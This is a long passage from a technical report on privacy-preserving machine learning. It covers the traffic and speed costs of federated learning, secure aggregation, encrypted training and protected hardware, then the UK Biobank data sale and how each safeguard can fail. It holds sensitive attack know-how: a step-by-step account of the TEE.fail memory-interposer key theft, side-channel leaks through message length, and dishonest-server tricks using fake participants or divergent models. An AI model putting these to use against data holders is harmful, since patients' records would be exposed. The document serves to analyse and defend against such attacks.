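Secure aggregation can increase total communication. *DisAgg* describes 32 bits per value as a standard choice, which would double the upload in this example and bring the 200 rounds to 1.2 TB. Kairouz and colleagues' 16-bit method would avoid the increase.

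Transferring 800 GB would be inconvenient but manageable for a hospital, since a 100-megabit-per-second connection could carry it in about 18 hours, spread over the whole training run. A phone uploading at 10 megabits per second would need 27 minutes to send a single update.

Adapters are the most effective way to reduce traffic. The model builder freezes a pretrained model and trains only a small set of added parameters. In an example from *Federated Customization of Large Models* (2026), this cut the traffic for an image model from 2.56 GB to 7 MB, but accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 92.1% to 88.1%. In another comparison, LoRA, a popular adapter that uses pairs of small matrices, was about as accurate as full training with 5% of the traffic.

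Adapters for large models are still sizeable. *FedSRD* (2025) calculates that LoRA adapters for a language model with about 3 billion parameters take 371 MB in each direction. Leaving out the less important values reduces the round trip from 742 MB to 74 MB. Over 200 rounds, the reduced traffic totals 15 GB, compared with roughly 2.5 TB for the full model.

Franklin (2026), in *A Measured Communication-Quality Frontier for Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning with Adaptive Phase-Switching*, measured the bytes that five LoRA methods sent. The best compromise trained both LoRA matrices at first and froze one when progress slowed. It used 40.5% less traffic than FLoRA, and the loss on new text rose by only 0.0063. But FLoRA is a high-traffic baseline, because each participant has to download everybody's adapters stacked together (*FLoRIST*, 2025).

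Compression that sends only the most important values is hard to combine with secure aggregation. The masks cancel only if all holders send values for the same parameters, but the most important parameters differ between holders. The holders must either agree on a common list, which may leave out parameters that matter to a holder with unusual data, or send values for every parameter.

Sending fewer updates avoids this problem. DiLoCo, a method for training language models in several places at once, lets each site take many training steps between exchanges. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), it has cut traffic by a factor of up to 500 for models of up to 10 billion parameters. It matched ordinary training at predicting text, but researchers have tested the models much less on later tasks. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025)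 combines infrequent exchanges with compressed updates and reports a lower final loss than DiLoCo.

Those experiments generally split one large text collection among the sites, so they are weak evidence about hospitals whose patients differ. Burkhart and colleagues' intensive-care study is closer to that situation, and its 77-million-parameter model gained nothing from more than ten exchanges. At two bytes per parameter, each hospital sends and receives a total of about 3 GB over ten exchanges.

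### What secure aggregation and protected hardware add

Secure aggregation adds little computing and communication when only a few organisations take part. In *SecFD-FL* (2026), five participants trained a model with 46,860 parameters to forecast demand for electric-car charging. They exchanged 640 bytes of keys once, and each needed about 10 milliseconds per round to create its masks. The masked updates were no larger than the originals.

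The overhead grows with the number of participants and the strength of the guarantee. To avoid pairwise masks, *DisAgg* has each phone split its update into pieces for a small committee of phones, which add up the pieces and return partial sums. The paper calculates that this is 4.6 times faster than *OPA* with 100,000 phones and 100,000 parameters, though committee members must send and receive more data. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) found that protecting against participants who break the rules and checking the server's arithmetic both added computing and communication.

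Training inside protected hardware now adds little overhead. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same jobs with and without protection on one server with eight graphics processors (GPUs). The protected runs used both Intel's secure virtual machines and NVIDIA's GPU protection, so the results reflect their combined overhead.

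| Job | Slowdown with protection |
|---|---|
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model | 13% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model that uses only some of its parameters at a time | 11% |
| Training the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit arithmetic | 24% |
| Running a trained model, well configured | 1–3% |
| Running a trained model, badly configured | 30–40% |

The calculations ran at almost full speed. The delay came from encrypting what the GPUs sent to one another and to the main processor. A ten-day training run would take about eleven days, a small delay compared with the accuracy losses above. The result also shows that the newest hardware does not impose the size limit on Google's protected training, which has so far produced models of up to 10 million parameters.

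Both researchers work at the company Confidential.ai, so they probably have a commercial interest in low overhead figures. They measured only one server. Protected GPUs cannot use the usual fast route for exchanging data between servers, so training across many machines could add considerably more overhead. This would not affect a hospital network adapting a medium-sized model on one machine.

### Why fully encrypted training remains costly

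Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Adding up encrypted updates this way is fairly easy. In the Swedish study, encrypting and decrypting an update took about 0.02 seconds, or 5 seconds over 250 rounds. The encrypted run took seven hours longer than plain FedAvg, but encryption can explain little of the delay, because the run with noise and no encryption took seven hours longer too. The encrypted model's AUROC was 0.686, as good as plain FedAvg's.

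Training entirely on encrypted data is much harder. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) points out that the server has to repeatedly compute the predictions, gradients and new parameters in encrypted form. Each operation is slow, the server has to refresh the encrypted numbers periodically so that errors don't build up, and it must replace many common functions with approximations. Capano and colleagues found that training on encrypted pooled data can be 1,000 times slower than ordinary training. Federated training that encrypts only the updates is about ten times faster than training on encrypted pooled data, but it reveals the intermediate models.

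Training language models on encrypted data is getting faster quickly, but it is still very slow. *Felid* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a two-layer language model to a batch of 16 encrypted examples in 650 seconds, eight times faster than the previous best system. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) estimates, from an older system on eight GPUs, that a model with 1.7 billion parameters would need about 2,820 seconds per example. At that rate, one pass through 10,000 examples would take nearly 11 months, or about six weeks with an eightfold speed-up. Protected hardware could do the same job in far less time, but its users would have to trust the chip maker.

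### The work that falls to staff

Every site in a federated network needs a machine that can train the model, and the slowest machine determines how long each round takes. In the Swedish study, Stockholm had 418,000 of the records but used a small rented machine with two processor cores. It trained for 142 seconds in each round, while the other sites finished in about 35 seconds and waited. The full federated run took 10.5 hours, compared with 7 seconds for pooled training on a larger server. Much of this gap comes from the settings, since the federated run made up to 5,000 passes through the data.

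Hospital computer departments also restrict network connections and software. Zhang and colleagues found in their international deployment that some institutions allow only outgoing connections, limit which programs staff may install, or control every transfer. If a hospital's ethics approval expires during the study and its machine keeps training, the results of the whole study may become unusable.

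Someone must then make the records comparable without seeing them all. Sites can send summaries, such as the average and spread of each column, which would reveal that a hospital records lengths of stay in hours. Adding noise once did little harm in Chushig-Muzo and colleagues' experiments, which suggests that a network can protect such summaries without much loss. But their design also has each holder send the exact minimum and maximum of every column, which are values from real people's records.

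When training fails, the model builder cannot open the records to find out why. The builder can test the code on synthetic data first, but Ponomareva and colleagues warn that such data is not automatically private, because the program that generates it may copy real records. Protected hardware also makes debugging harder. Asad and Grunseid note that NVIDIA switches off its detailed performance-tracing tools in protected mode and restricts precise timers, because both could leak information.

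Screening out harmful updates takes more computing when secure aggregation hides each one. A server that can read every update can apply a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each parameter, or Krum, which keeps the update closest to its neighbours. *PRoVeFL* (2026) applies such rules to encrypted updates. Each participant's work took about 0.2 seconds, but the server's calculations for a trimmed mean rose from 14 seconds with 50 participants to 161 seconds with 100. At that rate, 200 rounds would take the server about nine hours. Krum took more than 100 seconds with 100 participants.

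These rules can also throw out honest data. The three hospitals' first gradients for w were −2, −4 and −27. A trimmed mean would keep only −4 and discard hospital C, even though the model has the most to learn from that hospital's unusual patient.

### Who pays

| Cost | Federated training | Pooled training in protected hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Mostly the data holders | The model builder or host |
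| Traffic | Data holders and server, every round | One upload by each data holder |
| Preparing the records | Each data holder | Each data holder |
| Checking the code | Each data holder, or an auditor | Each data holder, or an auditor |
| Finding faults without seeing the data | The model builder, with help from staff at every site | The model builder |
| Accuracy lost to noise | Whoever uses the model | Whoever uses the model |

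A builder who does not pay for the computing has less reason to limit it. In the Swedish study, the plain FedAvg neural network stopped improving within about 20 rounds, but the sites trained for all 250. Stopping at 20 would have cut Stockholm's training time from almost ten hours to 47 minutes. Hospitals that supply the machines could ask for a stopping rule in the agreement.

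## What happens when a trusted party or its hardware fails

Noise, encryption and special hardware protect data only while certain people and machines behave as expected. A host has to control who takes records out, a chip has to hide its memory, and a coordinating server has to follow the protocol. If the host, chip or server fails, the design determines whose records leak, and often nobody would notice the leak.

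### Misuse of a pooled store

In April 2026, someone offered UK Biobank participants' records for sale. UK Biobank's platform already blocked downloads of the original files, but it did not yet check the files that researchers took out. UK Biobank's oversight committee believes the people involved altered the data inside the platform and then exported it.

Vetting the researchers did not help, because in two of the three cases the person who exported the data was not registered on the project. A postgraduate at the Second Xiangya Hospital used a colleague's login, and the resulting advertisement offered records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. A temporary employee at Tongji Hospital also used a registered researcher's account. The third case was still unexplained in June. Analysts traced a screenshot in the advertisement to a project at a Beijing hospital, but the dataset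 behind it had gone to a different project in Shanghai.

UK Biobank learned of the sale from an anonymous email. Its monitoring had missed all the advertisements, and an independent risk expert thought the organisation might never have found out without the tip. It could then trace the data by comparing what was on offer with what it had given each project. The committee believes nobody bought the records, but it relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts and had little chance to verify them. UK Biobank was still reviewing the platform's logs, which may be incomplete.

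Older copies are harder to control. UK Biobank allowed about 1,500 institutions to download data before August 2024, and about 700 had not confirmed deleting their copies. Researchers also accidentally publish data by including it with the analysis code that many journals require them to post online. Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* describes a Guardian investigation that found dozens of such exposures. One file contained hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. With one volunteer's agreement, a reporter found that person's diagnoses using only their month and year of birth and details of a major operation.

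UK Biobank knows of no one who has identified a participant without that participant's help. This is weak reassurance, because someone who recognised a neighbour in a leaked file would have no reason to report it.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute recommended platforms such as OpenSAFELY, which send researchers' code to the data. On such a platform, nobody could have browsed the records with a borrowed login. The host would still have to check results, because a program can write patients' records into its output. Louise Thomas, who develops ways to analyse medical images, objected in the same collection that researchers like her have to work with the images directly, and that their models can take months to build. About 200 institutions had exemptions that let them keep downloading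 data after 2024.

Closing the platform also stopped everyone's work at once, whereas in a federated network one hospital can stop without halting the others. In April, UK Biobank told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. According to *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Caixin, it had been shut for about half a year by mid-November. An independent security company had by then confirmed that the platform met the security requirements, and UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control national health data.

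### Breaches at the data holders

Moving the model to the data does not protect the records from an attack on the hospital or company that keeps them. Fadilpašić (2026), in *2.8 million people affected by data breach at Baylor Genetics*, reported that a breach at one genetic testing company affected more than five times as many people as UK Biobank has volunteers.

Hospitals that contribute to a pool also keep their own records, because they need them to treat patients, so pooling adds a target without removing any. Suppose thirty hospitals of equal size each have a 1% chance per year of losing all their records to an intruder. Together they lose an average of 0.3 hospitals' worth of records a year, whether or not they collaborate. A pool with the same 1% chance adds another 0.3, because one breach exposes all thirty hospitals' records. A pool with a 0.1% chance adds 0.03.

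Federated learning adds no copy of the records, but it adds a connection to each hospital. If that connection raised each hospital's chance of a breach from 1% to 1.2%, it would add 0.06, twice what the well-run pool adds. These figures are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones. The example shows that supporters of federated learning need evidence about the security of the connections as well as the dangers of pooling. The average also does not reflect a difference in scale, since the pool can lose everyone's records in one day.

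### Reading a protected processor's memory

A trusted execution environment is supposed to protect pooled records from the host. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that let someone who can open the computer undermine this protection. According to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), the first two work only on processors that use DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works on the latest processors, which use DDR5. TEE.fail also requires control of the computer's operating system, but the attack takes only about three minutes.

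*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its slot and exposes the traffic between the memory and the processor. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000 on second-hand equipment and assembled theirs with tweezers and simple soldering irons.

The interposer sees only encrypted data, but if the processor writes the same value to the same place in memory twice, the encrypted version is the same both times. Chuang and colleagues exploited this to steal the key that Intel processors rely on for signing attestation reports.

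1. They changed the operating system so that the memory they wanted to watch sat on the module with the interposer, and forced the processor to fetch data from memory instead of its internal cache.
2. To sign a report, the processor fills a table with values it has calculated in advance. It then works through a secret number a few bits at a time, and those bits determine which table entry it reads.
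3. The researchers recorded the encrypted form of each entry. When the processor later read an entry, they matched it to their list and learned a few bits of the secret.
4. One signing operation revealed enough to recover the key. They could then sign a false report about any computer.

If the host of the three hospitals' pool had such a key, it could run its own program on an ordinary computer and sign a report listing the hashes that the hospitals expect. The signature would be valid and the hashes would match, so A, B and C would send their decryption keys. The host could then read every record, and the hospitals could not detect this from the report.

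Chuang and colleagues showed that such forgeries work against real systems. The Intel machine they attacked had the up-to-date status that users are told to look for. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, so a program could appear to run on protected graphics processors while running without protection. On AMD's newest server chips, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the host's software does not hide the signals on the wires.

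AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, because its protection does not cover physical attacks. According to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, Intel also published an advisory and takes the same position on physical attacks. Intel has told the researchers that an update cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors. The weakness came from a decision to protect up to 1 terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes, which made stronger encryption harder to provide.

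The chip makers' position is reasonable if a trustworthy company guards the building. But many people use this hardware because they do not want to trust the operator, who usually has physical access to the machines. Chuang and colleagues suggest that users check that a machine sits in a secure cloud data centre, or accept only specific processors known to be in safe places. This would help the three hospitals if their host rented machines from a large cloud company, because a dishonest host would then need an accomplice inside the data centre. It would help less for phone users worried about Google, since Google runs both the data centres and the training. Daly and colleagues, who built Google's system, acknowledge that current hardware has security limitations.

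### What an insider can see from outside

An insider may not need to open the machine. Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google looked for ways a hypothetical insider could get around the privacy protections of the company's own platform. They studied queries that add up numbers by group, such as how many people use each app on each kind of phone. Several protected machines each count part of the data and send encrypted partial tables to another machine, which combines them and adds noise for differential privacy.

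The insider cannot read the partial tables but can see how long they are. In one example, the insider uploads data from fake phones that use five apps, all on Android, and arranges for one real phone to join them. If the real phone is an Android phone using Reddit, it belongs to a group already in the table, and the message is 190 bytes long. If it is an iPhone using Reddit, the table gains a row, and the message grows to 217 bytes. The noise does not hide this difference because the machines add it only after combining the tables.

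Memory use can reveal the same thing. A program that stores groups in a table usually reserves more memory whenever the number of groups reaches a certain threshold. The insider fills the table to just below that threshold and watches for a jump in memory use when the real phone's data arrives.

| What the insider observes | Access needed | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Length of messages between machines | Ability to watch network traffic | Random padding, already in Google's published code |
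| Memory in use | Remote access to the host computer | Growing the table at random points, a proposal |
| Timing of messages | Ability to watch network traffic | Open problem |
| Which data or code the program reads, and when stored data changes | Full control of the host computer | Open problem |

The padding has to be random, because a fixed amount would leave the 27-byte difference visible. Bell-Clark and colleagues add enough random padding that a message from a phone in a new group looks much like one from a phone in an existing group. If one phone could change the length by at most 27 bytes, their basic formula would add about 265 bytes on average for ε = 1 and δ = 1 in 10,000. The relative overhead is small for a large table and halves whenever the number of groups doubles.

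The study covers counting, not model training. Training is probably less vulnerable to the length attack, because the gradient of a given model takes up the same space whatever the data. But the time a program takes and the memory it reads can depend on a person's text. Techniques that hide memory access slow programs down and use more memory. Someone who only watched the traffic would leave the public log unchanged, so the system would appear to work correctly to the phones and outside reviewers.

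### A server that cheats at secure aggregation

Secure aggregation hides each update in a sum, but a dishonest server can try to control what else goes into that sum. The simplest method is to fill a round with fake phones and one real phone, then subtract the fake phones' updates from the sum to get the real phone's update. The real phone cannot detect this because it has no way of knowing whether the other phones exist.

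Hospitals can prevent this by agreeing on a list of members, giving each a digital certificate and refusing to take part with anyone else. Three hospitals could even confirm the list by telephone. When the participants are phones, there are too many for that, and they usually rely on the server for the list.

Cheu and colleagues note that the threat of fake participants led some designers to add distributed noise. This works only if enough of the other phones are real. If all but one of the 10,000 phones in the earlier example were fake and added no noise, the real phone would have noise of 0.05 protecting it instead of 5, and its privacy loss, measured in zCDP, would be 10,000 times larger than planned. Cheu and colleagues' system instead adds the full amount of noise inside protected hardware, so fake uploads do not weaken the protection as long as the hardware works.

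A server can also single out one participant by sending participants different models. Suppose the hospitals' model predicts a stay of zero days whenever wx + b is negative. The server sends hospital C the values w = 1 and b = 0, but sends A and B w = 1 and b = −100. A's and B's predictions are zero and stay zero if w or b changes slightly, so their gradients are zero. C's model predicts three days for a patient who stayed nine, giving gradients of −18 for w and −6 for b.

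The masks cancel correctly, and the server receives a sum of (−18, −6), which is C's update. Much as in the earlier example, the server can work out from those two numbers that the patient had severity 3 and stayed nine days. Each hospital sees only its own copy of the model, so none has reason to suspect anything.

Participants can detect a server that sends them different versions of the model by comparing hashes of the models they received before they send their updates. They can also use the hash when generating their masks, so that the masks cancel only if everyone has the same model. A server that sends two versions then gets a meaningless sum. For phones, the server could publish each round's hash in a public log that every phone checks. Google already uses such a log for its rules for processing phones' data.

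A dishonest server can also exploit the repair process for dropouts, because the rule against revealing both kinds of mask for one phone works only if everyone agrees on who dropped out. The server could tell some phones that C dropped out and others that C reported, then collect pieces of both kinds of mask. If it takes 400 pieces to rebuild a secret in a group of 1,000, the server needs responses from only 800 phones, 400 for each kind of mask. Requiring more than 500 pieces prevents this if all the phones are honest, because each phone reveals only one kind of piece for C. The threshold must be higher if some phones help the server. Phones can also sign and compare the list of who reported before they reveal anything.

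These checks do not stop a server from sending every data holder the same model crafted to extract records. To guard against that, holders also need to inspect the model or use differential privacy.

### Data holders who copy or corrupt the model

Federated learning exposes the builder's model to every data holder. A hospital that receives the model each round can save a copy undetected, leave the network and keep using it. This matters most when the model is valuable, as it is for drug companies, but it can also harm patients. UK Biobank's oversight committee warned that people could prompt AI models trained on participants' records to reproduce the data, so a stolen model may expose some of its training data.

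A holder can also send a harmful update. The hospitals' first gradients for w were −2, −4 and −27, averaging −11. If C sent 39 instead, the average would be +11, and the model would move just as far in the wrong direction. Clipping each gradient to a length of 5 would limit C's to 5, making the sum −1, so the model would still move the right way, though slowly.

Clipping works less well against subtle changes. A holder could train its copy to work normally on most scans but report no disease whenever a small mark appears in the corner. Tests on ordinary scans would not reveal this, and secure aggregation would hide the unusual update from the server.

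Intel's OpenFL, described by Daly and colleagues, addresses both problems by running the training in a TEE at each holder's site. Before sending the model, the server can check an attestation report from the holder's machine and encrypt the model so that only the approved program can decrypt it. The program also signs the update it returns, so the server can reject any update that comes from other code.

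A hospital could still supply false records, and the approved program would train on them correctly and sign the result. Limits on each data holder's influence and tests on trusted data would therefore remain necessary. A holder that can query the finished model could also train an imitation on its answers.

The 2025 physical attacks are a bigger problem here than in a central data centre, because the machine sits in the building of the party it is meant to restrain. A location check does not help when the machine is supposed to be in the hospital's server room. A hospital has little reason to risk its reputation by attacking a shared research model, but a drug company might gain more from a rival's secrets. Builders of very valuable models may therefore need to keep part of the model on their own machines, as in split learning, or limit who can join.

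### What would justify relying on each safeguard

| Safeguard | What can still go wrong | Evidence that would justify relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and access rules | An approved user, or someone with that user's login, copies the data | Audits of deletion, complete access logs, and checks on every file that leaves |
| Hardware makers | Someone with physical access reads memory or forges a report | Proof of where the machine is, an operator with no stake in the data, and tests by independent attackers |
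| Cryptography | The server invents participants or sends them different models | A security proof that covers a dishonest server, independent review of the code, and proof that the participants are real |
| Public logs | Everyone can see the code, but nobody notices a flaw | Independent reviewers who rebuild and read each version, and several parties watching the log |

Contracts mostly provide remedies after the harm. UK Biobank banned the hospitals involved from further access, and the UK's data protection regulator opened a separate inquiry into whether a third party had committed a crime. These steps may deter others, but they cannot recover copied files. A network that relies on contracts should at least be able to show which members have deleted their data, which UK Biobank could not do for about 700 institutions.

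Evidence that hardware is secure can go out of date quickly. A processor that passed every check in September 2025 could have been vulnerable to a published attack by the end of October, with no update available. Data holders therefore need a plan to withdraw approval from a type of chip and stop releasing new keys to it. They also need the chip maker and the host to be independent of each other, because a valid attestation report proves little if one party controls both.

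Cryptographic proofs do not depend on physical security, but they cover only the guarantees the protocol makes. Even if a protocol provably reveals only the sum of the participants' updates to the server, a server that controls all but one phone can subtract the fake updates and recover the remaining phone's update. The hospitals should ask for a proof that assumes a dishonest server and for a way to check the membership list themselves.

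Public logs make cheating easier to discover, because a host that publishes harmful code leaves a permanent record of it. But the protection depends on someone reading the code before the data arrives. For Google's system, outside researchers could also use a test machine they fully control to try the attacks that Bell-Clark and colleagues left open.
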